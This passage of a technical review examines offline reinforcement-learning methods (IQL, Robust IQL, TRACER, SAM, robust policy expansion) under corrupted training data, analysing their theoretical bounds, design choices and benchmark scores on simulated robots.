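- ζ'ᵢ is the largest ratio, in either direction, between π_D and π_μ for any action in the state of record i. It measures corruption of states and actions, and equals 1 if the two policies agree.
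- ζ is the total corruption, the sum of 2ζᵢ + ln ζ'ᵢ over all records.
- M measures coverage. It bounds how much more often each target policy visits a state-action pair than the corresponding data contain it, and it cannot be less than 1.
- e₁ and e₂ are the imitation errors on clean and corrupted data. Each is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the target policy to the policy that the network actually learns.

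Let J be the expected return of IQL trained on clean data and J̃ its expected return after training on corrupted data. Then

J − J̃ ≤ √(2M) · R_max/(1 − γ)² · (√e₁ + √e₂) + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N).

The first term is the ordinary cost of imperfect imitation, which usually shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is the cost of corruption.

The logarithm makes the bound much less sensitive to errors in action frequencies than to errors in Bellman targets. If corruption makes an action 100 times as frequent as it should be, the record adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to ζ, while an error of 100 in the Bellman target adds 200.

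### How the proof works

The proof splits the loss into three differences in return: between the policy learned on clean data and its target, between the clean and corrupted targets, and between the corrupted target and the policy learned on corrupted data. The first and third differences give the imitation errors, and the second gives the corruption term.

All three use the performance difference lemma, a standard result that expresses the gap between two policies' returns in terms of the advantages of their actions at each step. No Q-value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ), and the lemma introduces another factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the gap is at most R_max/(1 − γ)² times the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities.

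Pinsker's inequality then bounds that difference by √(2·KL), which is where the square roots in the theorem come from.

For the two targets, the KL divergence is easy to bound because both have explicit formulas. At a recorded action, corruption can increase the action's own weight by a factor of at most ζ'ᵢ · exp(ζᵢ). It can also reduce the sum of all weights, by which the formula divides, by the same factor. The ratio of the two target probabilities is therefore at most

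(ζ'ᵢ)² · exp(2ζᵢ).

For example, suppose the action frequencies are correct and the error in the Bellman target is at most 0.1. The ratio is then at most exp(0.2), or 1.22, so an action with probability 0.30 under the clean target can have probability at most 0.37 under the corrupted one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the records gives a quantity proportional to ζ/N. The coverage constant M accounts for the difference between the recorded states and those the policy will visit.

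### Where the guarantee gives out

As in the bound of Ye and colleagues, the corruption term vanishes with more data only if ζ grows more slowly than N. In the experiments, a fixed 30% of the data is corrupted, so ζ/N stays roughly constant and the term does not vanish.

The theorem guarantees something only if ζ is tiny. Suppose γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and M = 1, the best possible coverage. The corruption term is then 20,000 · √(ζ/N), but no policy can have a return above 100, so the bound is informative only if ζ/N is below 0.000025. In a dataset of a million transitions, ζ must be less than 25. Recording a reward as 0 instead of 1 adds 2 to ζ, so thirteen such errors are too many. If 30% of the rewards are wrong by 1, the bound on the loss is about 15,500, or 155 times the largest possible loss.

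False next states are even worse. ζᵢ allows for every possible value function, including one that jumps from 0 to 100 between two neighbouring states. Even a slight displacement can therefore count as an error of 100 when the true next state is certain. A single displaced next state among a million records adds about 200 to ζ and makes the bound vacuous.

Yang and colleagues argue that if a fraction ε of the records is false, their corruption term is of the order √ε, the same rate that Zhang and colleagues obtained for robust LSVI under partial coverage, and that IQL achieves it without robust regression. Their theorem also allows every record to be slightly wrong, whereas under the ε-contamination model ε would then be 1 and there would be no guarantee. But the comparison of rates leaves out the factor of 20,000. The rate is also weaker than the one Ye and colleagues proved for a different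 algorithm, whose corruption term is proportional to ζ/N instead of its square root. When ζ/N is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, a hundred times as large.

Continuous actions cause another problem because each exact state has only one recorded action, so π_D gives every other action zero probability there. Taken literally, ζ'ᵢ is then infinite even with uncorrupted data. The theorem makes sense for a finite set of states and actions with many records of each, which the robot experiments don't have.

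The most consequential assumption is that IQL has already found the optimal value function V\*. Both targets contain the same correct V\*, so corruption can affect only the last calculation of the weights. In practice, IQL learns V from corrupted data, so V contains errors too, and the theorem leaves out the most likely cause of the collapse on Hopper. Yang and colleagues' justification for the assumption replaces IQL's squared error with the Huber loss, so it does not cover the version they tested. Even on clean data, IQL provably recovers the optimal values only as τ approaches 1, and the experiments use 0.7.

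Xu and Chen changed only the optimiser that trains the value network and left IQL's loss functions as they were. In their tests with randomly corrupted states, alone or together with actions and rewards, IQL's average score rose from 34.5 to 44.4. This is evidence that errors in V matter, because changing the optimiser would have helped little if IQL had already found the right value function.

Finally, the theorem compares the policy IQL learns from corrupted data with the one it learns from clean data, not with the best policy. A method that ignores its data would satisfy such a guarantee perfectly without learning a useful policy.

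### What the theorem still explains

The theorem's numbers are of no practical use, but the theorem reflects a real difference between weighted imitation and a search for the highest Q-value. Suppose a state has two equally good actions, each with half of the records, and an error raises the estimated value of one by 0.1. A policy that always chooses the action with the higher estimate switches to that one completely. The imitation target with β = 1 gives it a probability of only 0.525, or 0.73 if the error is 1. Small errors therefore cause small changes in the policy, and the many true records of the other action still influence it.

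The protection weakens as β grows. In the general form of the proof, β multiplies ζᵢ, so at β = 0 the policy is plain cloning, and errors in rewards and next states have no effect on it. At β = 3, the experimental setting, an error of 1 gives the overvalued action a probability of 0.95. This matches the trade-off in the scores, where cloning loses almost nothing to random corruption but starts far lower, and IQL is somewhat less stable because it exploits the rewards.

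The definition of ζᵢ may also explain why false next states do more harm than false rewards of ordinary size. A reward that is wrong by R_max shifts its Bellman target by R_max, but at γ = 0.99 a false next state can shift the target by up to 100 times as much.

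## Robust IQL: three changes and what each contributes

IQL's main weakness in the corruption tests was false next states, which left its score near zero on Hopper. Yang and colleagues traced this failure to the targets from which IQL learns its Q-function, and made three changes to the algorithm to create Robust IQL (RIQL). RIQL addresses data corruption but not deployment shift.

### Heavy tails in the Bellman targets

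To see what corruption does to IQL, Yang and colleagues trained it for three million steps and then examined 2,048 samples of the Bellman target r + γV(s'). Corrupted rewards hardly changed the distribution of the targets, but corrupted next states gave it heavy tails, so targets very far from the average became much more common.

They measured this with the kurtosis,

κ = average of (X − X̄)⁴ / (average of (X − X̄)²)²,

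which is 3 for a normal distribution. The fourth power makes it very sensitive to extremes. If half of 100 targets lie 1 above their average and half lie 1 below, κ is 1. Moving one target to 10 above and another to 10 below raises κ to 22.6. On Hopper and Walker2d, corrupted next states increased the kurtosis significantly, and IQL's returns were generally lower where the kurtosis was higher.

Corrupting rewards and corrupting next states probably have different effects because the errors differ in size. A random false reward lies between −30 and 30, which is small on a plot of targets that spans −1,000 to 1,000 around their mean. A false next state replaces V(s') with the network's output for a state that may be physically impossible, and that output can be far off.

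The diagnosis has two weak points. The samples come from the end of training, when V has already learned from the corrupted data, so the heavy tails may be partly a result of IQL's failure and not only its cause. The kurtosis also pools the targets of all states, so it mixes errors with real differences between good and bad states.

### Normalising states and next states together

The first change takes place before training. RIQL computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each state dimension over all recorded states and next states:

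μ = (1/2N) · Σ (sᵢ + s'ᵢ)

σ² = (1/2N) · Σ [(sᵢ − μ)² + (s'ᵢ − μ)²]

Robust IQL then replaces s with (s − μ)/σ and s' with (s' − μ)/σ. Yang and colleagues compute μ and σ from states and next states together because either can be corrupted without the other. The value network V also takes both as input, and with separate statistics it would receive the same physical state as two different inputs.

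Normalisation improved IQL in most settings with corrupted data, although earlier work had found that it makes little difference in offline RL. According to the paper, this is probably because normalisation stops dimensions with large values from having undue influence. For example, if a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a velocity has a standard deviation of 5, noise of up to one standard deviation changes the angle by at most 0.1 but the velocity by up to 5. The noise in the velocity can then swamp the information in the angle. After normalisation, both errors are at most 1.

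The mean and standard deviation are computed from the corrupted data and are not robust statistics. This hardly matters in the benchmark, because uniform noise of up to one standard deviation in 30% of the records raises σ by only about 5%. But if a faulty sensor logged a few values of 1,000,000, σ would become so large that all ordinary readings would be nearly identical after normalization.

### The Huber loss

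IQL fits its Q-function with a squared error, so the influence of a record grows in proportion to its error. RIQL uses the Huber loss instead. With x = r + γV(s') − Q(s,a), the loss is

x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ.

The gradient of the Huber loss determines how strongly a record influences the fit. It is x/δ for small errors x and 1 or −1 for large ones. The table compares the influence of an error of 0.5 with that of an error of 10.

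| Loss | Error of 0.5 | Error of 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, ½x² | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Huber, δ = 3 | 0.17 | 1 | 6 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Huber, δ = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose ten similar records should all have a target of 50, but a false next state has turned one target into −500. The squared loss puts Q at the average, which is −5. The Huber loss with δ = 1 puts it where nine small upward pulls balance one downward pull of 1:

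9 × (50 − Q) = 1, so Q = 49.89.

Adding only the Huber loss to IQL greatly improved its returns when next states were corrupted. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) describes RIQL as IQL with a Huber loss, intended particularly to counter attacks on the dynamics.

The Huber loss does harm when a rare target is genuine. In the earlier example, an action leads to a state worth 100 in one case out of ten and to a worthless state otherwise. Its true value is 10, which is also the estimate that minimizes the squared loss. The Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 9 × Q = 1, or Q ≈ 0.11, because it limits the influence of the rare success as it would that of a false record. This problem hardly appears with the simulated robots, since the same action in the same state practically always has the same outcome. It could be serious in medicine, where a treatment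 may help only some patients.

### What Lemma 5 assumes

Yang and colleagues justify the Huber loss with a result they call Lemma 5. It holds V fixed and assumes that every recorded target equals the correct expected target plus noise:

r + γV(s') = r(s,a) + γE[V(s̃)] + ε.

Here r(s,a) is the true reward and s̃ a next state drawn from the true environment. The noise ε must average zero, and the average of |ε|^(1+ν) must be finite for some ν > 0. The second condition is weak. If ν is below 1, the variance may be infinite, and the squared loss loses its usual guarantee. The Huber estimate, in contrast, has an error of at most the order of

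N^(−min{ν/(1+ν), 1/2})

at every state-action pair. With a million records, this factor is 0.001 for ν = 1 and 0.01 for ν = 0.5. As N grows, the estimate converges to the correct target.

The first condition is the problem, because an attacker can choose noise that doesn't average zero. Suppose the correct target is 50, and the attacker chooses next states that lower it to 20 in 30% of the records. The noise then averages −9, and an estimate that converges to the average target ends at 41. The benchmark's random corruption probably violates the condition too. It adds symmetric noise to the next states, but the resulting errors in V(s') need not be symmetric. For example, if tipping a balanced robot in either direction lowers its value, the errors would be negative on average.

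The lemma also needs a suitable δ. Its proof applies a theorem from Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, whose main point is that the threshold should adapt to the sample size, the dimension and the moments of the noise. RIQL keeps δ fixed during training. In the example of the attacker, this is an advantage. With δ = 1, seven small upward pulls balance three downward pulls of 1, so

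7 × (50 − Q) = 3 and Q = 49.57,

much closer to 50 than the average of 41. The fixed threshold thus offers some protection that the lemma does not describe, because it keeps Q near the majority of the records. This only works where most records of similar states and actions are sound. (Like the theorem about IQL, the proof also needs a finite table of states and actions.)

### From the lower of two Q-functions to a quantile of several

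IQL usually trains two Q-functions and uses the lower of their two estimates to update both V and the policy, a technique called clipped double Q-learning. Yang and colleagues tested whether this matters by also training IQL with a single Q-function, which did notably worse on Hopper and Walker2d under most types of corruption. Their explanation is that the two Q-functions' estimates differ more on corrupted records, so the minimum falls further below the average there and the policy imitates those records less.

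With corrupted next states, the result reversed and the single Q-function did better. In standard IQL, the average Q-value on Hopper fell towards −4,000 during training. Heavy-tailed targets make the two networks produce very different Q-values, so the smaller of the two is well below their average. Training fits V to this smaller value and then uses V to compute the next targets, so the Q-values fall further with each round.

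A simplified calculation shows when this decline has no limit. If the minimum subtracted a fixed amount p in every round, the values would settle about p/(1 − γ) too low, or 100p for γ = 0.99. But disagreement may grow with the size of the values. Suppose the current value is −X and the minimum subtracts a share k of X. Leaving out rewards and the expectile, one round of training changes −X to

−(γ + k) · X.

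This grows without limit as soon as k exceeds 1 − γ, so a penalty of just over 1% of the value is enough.

RIQL therefore trains K Q-functions and uses their α-quantile, Q_α. It sorts the K estimates from lowest to highest and takes the one at position α(K − 1) + 1, interpolating if the position falls between two estimates. With two functions this gives

Q_α = (1 − α) · min(Q₁, Q₂) + α · max(Q₁, Q₂),

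so K = 2 and α = 0 recovers IQL's minimum. With five functions, α = 0.25 picks the second-lowest estimate and α = 0.5 the median. For α = 0.1 the position is 1.4, which lies 40% of the way from the lowest estimate to the second-lowest.

| Five Q-values | Average | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 47, 48, 49, 50 | 48 | 46 | 46.4 | 47 | 48 |
| 28, 38, 48, 58, 68 | 48 | 28 | 32 | 38 | 48 |
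| −500, 47, 48, 49, 50 | −61.2 | −500 | −281.2 | 47 | 48 |

The first two sets have the same average, but the networks in the second disagree more, so at α = 0.25 its estimate is 10 below the average, compared with 1 for the first. If V(s) is 46 and β is 3, the advantages are 1 and −8. The policy imitates the first action with a weight of about 20 and almost ignores the second. In the last set, one network has collapsed. This has no effect at α = 0.25, but at α = 0.1 the estimate still falls to −281.2. For Hopper with corrupted next states, Yang and colleagues used the median.

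For normally distributed Q-values with standard deviation σ, an approximation in the paper puts the lower of two estimates 0.59σ below the average, the second-lowest of five 0.50σ below, and the lowest of five 1.18σ below. Using the second-lowest of five (K = 5, α = 0.25) therefore penalises ordinary disagreement about as much as IQL's minimum of two does, but a single extremely low estimate cannot make the result extreme. During training, the measured penalty was larger on the corrupted data than on the clean data.

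EDAC and MSG penalize disagreement on unrecorded actions, while RIQL penalizes it on recorded data, which those methods largely treat as accurate. Accurate records of rare situations may cause disagreement too and lose influence, as they do with the uncertainty weights of Ye and colleagues. The ensemble can also fail to detect an error that is consistent across many records, because all K networks learn from the same rewards and the same V and may converge on the same wrong value.

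### The full training loop

After normalising the data, RIQL repeats the following steps three million times, each time with a random batch of 256 transitions:

1. Compute Q_α(s,a) from the K Q-functions. Update V with IQL's expectile loss at τ = 0.7, using Q_α(s,a) in place of Q(s,a).
2. Update each Q-function separately to reduce the Huber loss of r + γV(s') − Qᵢ(s,a).
3. Compute the advantage A_α = Q_α(s,a) − V(s), and update the policy to imitate the recorded action with weight exp(βA_α), where β = 3.

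Robust IQL keeps the quadratic expectile loss for V, so an action that all K networks overestimate still pulls V(s) up as strongly as it would in IQL.

In the main experiments, IQL and RIQL both use a policy that outputs a single action for each state. IQL's original code uses a Gaussian distribution over actions, which generally did worse on corrupted data. RIQL worked with either. Yang and colleagues found the Gaussian version more stable and easier to tune, but the single-action version did better on average at higher corruption rates. RIQL's additional networks add little training time. It took 9.2 seconds to run 1,000 training steps on Hopper, compared with 8.7 for IQL, 14.1 for EDAC and 22.8 for CQL.

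### Results on the corruption benchmark

The table gives normalised scores under the main benchmark settings, averaged over the three robots.

| Corrupted element | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Rewards | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
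| All twelve tests | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

RIQL's average score was 17.0% lower under random corruption than on clean data, and 22.0% lower under adversarial corruption. Tests with corrupted next states account for about 59% of its total gain over IQL under random corruption and 48% under adversarial corruption. With random errors in the next states, the score rose from 1.3 with IQL to 51.5 with RIQL on Hopper, and from 17.7 to 78.2 on Walker2d. The gain on HalfCheetah was smaller, and with adversarial errors in the next states RIQL scored 35.8 there, the same as behaviour cloning.

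RIQL's gains on next states depend partly on how the benchmark stores its data. The benchmark alters next states independently of states. If the transitions are kept in their original order, however, each next state appears again as the state of the following transition, so comparing the two would reveal many of these errors. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* stores whole trajectories and therefore corrupts only states, actions and rewards. RIQL's largest advantage is thus most relevant when the order of the transitions has been lost, or when errors enter after the data have been split into separate transitions.

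RIQL had the highest score in nine of the twelve random tests. With noisy actions, MSG and EDAC both beat it on HalfCheetah (52.0 and 47.4 against 42.9), and EDAC won on Hopper (100.8 against 90.6). With noisy states, behaviour cloning won on HalfCheetah (33.4 against 27.3). In the adversarial tests, MSG beat RIQL on HalfCheetah with corrupted actions (37.3 against 31.7) and with corrupted rewards (47.7 against 44.1). RIQL's largest loss was on Hopper with adversarial states, where it scored 50.8 and CQL scored 78.0. So pessimism about unrecorded actions can still be the better choice when a user knows that only certain elements are wrong.

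Higher-quality data left less room for improvement. On the medium-expert datasets with random corruption, RIQL averaged 95.3, IQL 81.5 and cloning 69.3. The baseline closest in purpose to RIQL was UWMSG, the uncertainty-weighted method of Ye and colleagues. It averaged 34.0 in the twelve random tests on medium-replay data, compared with 17.0 for MSG and 60.0 for RIQL.

Yang and colleagues also doubled the corruption scale on Walker2d and Hopper. RIQL averaged 71.6 against IQL's 46.6 with random errors, and 46.6 against 20.8 with adversarial ones. But RIQL lost most of its resistance to adversarial actions. Its score fell from 66.1 at the original scale to 7.9 on Walker2d, and from 63.6 to 23.8 on Hopper. Unexpectedly, with random noise in the states, RIQL scored higher on Walker2d at the doubled scale (50.3) than at the original one (28.4). The paper does not explain this result, which suggests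 that scale alone is a poor measure of a corrupted dataset's difficulty.

### What each change contributes

For the ablation, Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time on Walker2d and Hopper. They corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states independently, each in 20% of the transitions, so about 59% of the transitions contained at least one error. Every removal reduced the average return, and removing the Huber loss reduced it most. When they corrupted only one element at a time, normalisation helped with all four. The quantile helped mainly with states and actions, and the Huber loss mainly with rewards and next states.

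If corrupted rewards hardly change the tails of the target distribution, the original diagnosis of heavy tails cannot explain why the Huber loss helps against them. But the pooled kurtosis may be the wrong measure, because a reward that is wrong by 30 can be an extreme error for its own state and action and still barely affect a distribution that covers all states.

Another experiment varied the rate of random corruption on Walker2d from 0 to 50%. RIQL was the most robust of the four methods, especially with corrupted rewards and next states. EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive to 10% corruption of states, rewards or next states. Corrupted states were the hardest case for RIQL. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the policy trains partly on corrupted states but has to act on clean ones.

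### Tuning and variation between runs

RIQL's results come from settings chosen for each robot and each type of corruption. Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations (two values of K, three of α and four of δ) and used nine of them across the twelve tests with random corruption. They kept IQL at τ = 0.7 and β = 3 throughout. Some of RIQL's lead may therefore come from the search, particularly where the difference is small. Choosing the settings also requires knowledge that the owner of a real dataset may lack, such as which element is corrupted, and normally a clean environment for comparing the candidates. When all four elements were corrupted, K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1 gave the best or nearly the best results on both Hopper and Walker2d, so these values are a reasonable starting point when the type of corruption is unknown.

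Anyone who reuses the published values of δ should check their meaning, because the paper's discussion of its settings contradicts the formula for the Huber loss. In the formula, the loss is linear for nearly all errors when δ is small. According to the discussion, a small δ makes the loss resemble the squared error, and δ = 0.1 behaves most like IQL. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024), which uses RIQL's settings in some of its tests, agrees with the formula and associates low values with the linear treatment of large errors.

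The scores also vary widely between the four training runs. With adversarial next states, RIQL scored 65.7 ± 21.1 on Hopper and 60.6 ± 21.8 on Walker2d, still clearly better than IQL's scores, which were close to zero. The evidence is weaker on Hopper with adversarial rewards, where RIQL scored 65.8 ± 9.8 and IQL 57.3 ± 9.7. If the ± figures are standard deviations, that difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error. Xu and Chen reproduced one of the less favourable results. Their run of RIQL on HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted states scored 26.0, close to the original 27.3.

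## Later methods for corrupted data

RIQL limits the influence of extreme errors but does not estimate which records contain them. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* introduced TRACER in November 2024. TRACER keeps RIQL's ensemble, Huber loss and weighted imitation, and adds a measure of how suspect each transition is. Three newer papers change the optimiser, the online training that follows the offline phase, or the form of the policy. All the tests below concern data corruption, not deployment shift.

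### A distribution in place of a single value

An ordinary Q-function gives one number for each action, its average return. TRACER learns the whole distribution of returns that may follow. Its network D_p(s,a,r) estimates the p-quantile, the level that the return stays below with probability p. For each transition, training draws 32 random values of p between 0 and 1 and reduces

|p − 1(x < 0)| · Huber(x), with x = r + γZ_p'(s') − D_p(s,a,r).

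Z is the corresponding distribution for states, and p' is a second random level. The asymmetric weight has the same form as in IQL's expectile, but it varies with p, so the network learns poor outcomes at low levels and good ones at high levels. IQL's expectile loss then fits Z at each level, using the α-quantile of five such networks, as in RIQL. To train the policy, TRACER combines the samples into an ordinary Q-value and imitates the recorded actions with IQL's exponential weights.

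Learning a distribution changes the effect of the Huber loss. In the earlier example, where an action leads to a state worth 100 in one case out of ten, RIQL's estimate was 0.11 and the true value was 10. Exact quantiles would be 100 at a tenth of the levels and 0 at the rest, so their average is the correct 10. But a false record also counts fully in the average. If nine targets are 50 and a false one is −500, the exact quantiles average −5, whereas RIQL's estimate stayed at 49.89. In this idealised case, the Huber loss no longer protects TRACER from false records, so TRACER needs another form of protection.

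### Recorded data as evidence about the value

Bayesian inference updates a belief about something unknown from observations. Here the unknown is the distribution of action values, and the observations are the recorded states, actions and rewards. All of these are related to the action value, so a corrupted one should be inconsistent with the others.

TRACER trains three small networks, each of which predicts one element from the value and other parts of the transition. For the reward, training reduces

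½ · [(μ − r)²/σ² + ln σ²],

where μ is the predicted reward and σ the network's estimate of its own error. A larger σ makes a wrong prediction cheaper, but the logarithm charges for it. States and actions have the same loss, and in practice a Huber loss replaces the square.

A further loss links these predictions back to the value. TRACER draws a reward r̂ from the prediction and reduces

Huber(D(s,a,r) − D(s,a,r̂)),

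and does the same with a predicted state and a predicted action. This should make the value depend less on any single recorded element. TRACER has no network that predicts next states, which affect the value mainly through the Bellman target.

The procedure is only loosely Bayesian. An exact derivation would need a formula for the distribution of the corrupted data, which is unknown. The paper therefore reverses the direction of the KL divergence and treats every element as normally distributed, although the benchmark uses uniform noise and its adversarial corruption flips the signs of rewards.

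### Entropy as a sign of corruption

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. TRACER estimates the entropy H of each transition's return distribution and multiplies the prediction loss and the linking loss by

1 / exp(H).

For a normal distribution, exp(H) is about 4.13 times the standard deviation, so a transition whose returns have a standard deviation of 20 would get a quarter of the weight of one with a standard deviation of 5. The actual ratio differs because TRACER first divides the entropies in each batch by the mean of the sampled values. In the paper's description, this weight does not apply to the quantile loss or the imitation step, so a suspect transition still supplies a Bellman target at full weight, and the policy still imitates its action.

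The experimenters tested whether entropy could identify corrupted transitions by labelling those transitions and hiding the labels from the algorithm. Every 50 epochs they drew 500 batches, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted transitions, and counted how many batches had higher average entropy for the corrupted transitions. The count oscillated but rose during training. Corrupted transitions tended to have higher entropy even when TRACER did not use the entropy-based weights, and using the weights improved the scores.

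However, comparing averages is much easier than judging single transitions. Suppose corrupted transitions have an entropy only 0.3 standard deviations higher than clean ones. The corrupted half of a batch would then have the higher average about 88% of the time, but a single corrupted transition would have higher entropy than a single clean one only 58% of the time. The weights act on single transitions, so the batch test overstates how well they separate corrupted transitions from clean ones.

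Entropy also rises where outcomes naturally vary, so the method would give less weight to true records of a treatment that helps only some patients. The simulated robots are too predictable to test this. Their medium-replay data mix good and bad policies, so the same situation can continue in different ways, but the paper does not compare false records with true records that vary naturally.

The effect of entropy-based weighting is harder to predict for rare transitions. A return distribution describes the randomness of outcomes, not uncertainty from a lack of data. If a state appears only once, the network may fit a narrow distribution around its single target, which would make a false record look certain. The network may instead generalise from dissimilar neighbours and fit a wide distribution, which would reduce the weight of a correct record. Entropy is most informative where many similar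 transitions agree and a few differ.

### Results with one and with four corrupted elements

The paper repeats the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used for RIQL, and adds a test in which all four elements are corrupt at once. In that test, the experimenters pick 30% of the transitions separately for states, actions, rewards and next states. The chance that a transition escapes all four rounds is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so

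1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76,

and about 76% of transitions contain at least one error. Most of them are only partly wrong: 41% of all transitions have exactly one false element, and fewer than 1% have four. But a Bellman target is false if either the reward or the next state is, which happens in 51% of cases. RIQL's Huber loss works best where most similar records are sound, and here that is no longer true.

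The table gives normalised scores averaged over the three robots.

| Corrupted element | RIQL, random | TRACER, random | RIQL, adversarial | TRACER, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 39.4 | 43.2 | 52.2 | 57.1 |
| Actions | 72.7 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 56.6 |
| Rewards | 70.5 | 70.4 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Next states | 57.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| All four at once | 23.3 | 28.5 | 17.3 | 20.6 |

When only one element of the data is corrupted, TRACER is barely better than RIQL, and all of its advantage comes from settings with corrupted states or actions. TRACER beats RIQL in 16 of these 24 settings and ties it in two, though the paper reports all 18 as wins. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The clearest gain is on Hopper with adversarially corrupted states, where TRACER scored 64.5 and RIQL 50.8, though CQL did better than both.

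TRACER's scores with false next states are close to RIQL's, so the loss of outlier protection in the idealised calculation seems to do little harm in practice. The paper does not identify what compensates for this loss.

With all four elements corrupted, TRACER averaged 24.5 over the six tests, compared with 20.3 for RIQL, 18.3 for IQL and 16.0 for behaviour cloning. Under adversarial corruption, most of TRACER's gain over RIQL comes from Walker2d, where TRACER scored 17.2 and RIQL 9.2. Plain IQL scored 16.6 there, so TRACER mainly avoided a failure specific to RIQL. On Hopper with adversarial corruption, TRACER and RIQL scored almost the same, at 24.8 and 24.7.

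Other datasets show much larger differences. On Hopper's medium-expert data with random errors in all four elements, TRACER scored 55.5, RIQL 3.9 and IQL 1.4. On the equivalent Walker2d data, they scored 47.0, 23.6 and 20.6. In two mazes for a four-legged robot, IQL and RIQL never reached the goal, and TRACER scored only 7.5 and 6.6.

The paper also varied the corruption rate on Hopper's medium-replay data.

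| Rate for each element | Transitions with an error | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 43.9 | 79.6 |
| 20% | 59% | 55.9 | 64.0 |
| 30% | 76% | 22.5 | 28.8 |
| 40% | 87% | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| 50% | 94% | 15.6 | 19.7 |

TRACER's advantage is largest when most transitions are still entirely correct. At a corruption rate of 50%, its score is close to the 18.5 that cloning reached at 30%. The results vary enough that RIQL scored higher at 20% than at 10%.

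One experiment tested whether the Bayesian part matters by removing it and keeping the return distributions, which amounts to RIQL with quantile regression. Both versions were trained four times on Walker2d, with random errors in all four elements and the same Huber threshold. The full method did better, so its gain on this dataset does not come only from learning a distribution. One robot and one kind of corruption are not enough to show that the same holds elsewhere.

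The theoretical guarantee adds little to RIQL's. It uses the same measure of total corruption, ζ, and bounds the change in the distribution of returns with a corruption term of

2M · R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(1 − exp(−Mζ/N)).

This bound is no better than IQL's when ζ/N is small. The term levels off as ζ/N grows, but at 200 times the largest possible return with the earlier example values. The proof again assumes the optimal value function and covers only the imitation step, so it does not explain why entropy weights should help.

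TRACER is also slower than RIQL. By the paper's estimate, 1,000 training steps on Hopper take 19.4 seconds with TRACER and 9.2 with RIQL, mainly because of TRACER's 32 return samples and extra prediction networks.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The optimiser that Xu and Chen used for IQL's value network is called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). They suspect that corrupted data lead training into sharp minima, where a small change in the network's parameters raises the loss steeply. SAM looks for flat minima instead, in two steps. With parameters θ and loss L, it first moves uphill by a fixed distance ρ:

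θ' = θ + ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖.

SAM then computes the gradient at θ' and uses it to update the original θ. This aims to keep the worst loss within distance ρ of θ low. Suppose two minima both have a loss of zero, and the loss grows as 50x² at distance x from one and as 0.5x² from the other. At ρ = 0.1, the worst nearby losses are 0.5 and 0.005, so SAM's objective is lower at the second minimum. Every update of V requires a second gradient computation.

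SAM clearly improved IQL's scores with random corruption and helped even more with adversarial corruption, where it raised the average score from 22.5 to 36.0. Nearly half of that increase came from one test, Hopper with corrupted states, actions and rewards, where the score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 ± 27.9. SAM raised RIQL's average score from 34.0 to 39.5 with random corruption and from 38.2 to 40.1 with adversarial corruption.

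Xu and Chen's description of the gains as consistent fits IQL, which improved in all 12 tests, but not RIQL, which got worse in four. On Hopper with adversarial errors in all three elements, for example, RIQL's score fell from 60.4 to 49.8.

The evidence is also limited because the work is a short student abstract with three training runs per result and no tests on corrupted next states, IQL's main weakness. Xu and Chen used values of ρ between 0.1 and 1.0 for different robots and corruption modes but left the baselines at their published settings. They chose to apply SAM only to V after experiments with RIQL on a single dataset, HalfCheetah with random errors in the states, where applying it to the policy or the Q-functions alone lowered the score. On that dataset, IQL with SAM scored 33.3, RIQL with SAM scored 33.7 and TRACER scored 34.2, but behaviour cloning had already scored 33.4 in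 the original benchmark.

A flat minimum also does not guarantee correct values, because a network can fit false records as smoothly as true ones if the false records agree with each other. The results support SAM as a low-compute addition to IQL and justify a larger test, particularly on false next states.

### Online training after and during corruption

Offline policies are often trained further in the environment, which might repair the effects of bad data. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (September 2025) tests a case where the new data are also corrupted. The researchers corrupted 30% of the offline transitions and then, with probability 0.5, each new transition as it was stored, but left the environment itself unchanged.

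Continuing to train online helped IQL a little but harmed RIQL, whose score fell from 58.4 to 54.9 on average and from 78.3 to 29.2 on Hopper with noisy states. The paper attributes this to heavy tails in the policy's action distribution, which give poor actions a small but real probability. Offline tests use only the most probable action, so the tails do not affect the scores. During online training, the program samples from the whole distribution and sometimes takes those poor actions.

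On Hopper, corruption raised the excess kurtosis of the policy's actions well above the 0.3 measured for IQL trained on clean data (a normal distribution has 0). RIQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's, even though RIQL limits the effect of heavy-tailed Bellman targets. These measurements fit the explanation but do not prove it, since corrupted data also damage the value estimates that guide online learning.

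The remedy, robust policy expansion (RPEX), builds on policy expansion (PEX). PEX freezes the offline policy and trains a second one beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and PEX chooses between the two with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ controls how strongly the choice favours the higher value. RPEX adds a correction, so that each action's weight becomes

exp(Q/λ) + κ · (Q − V)/π(a|s),

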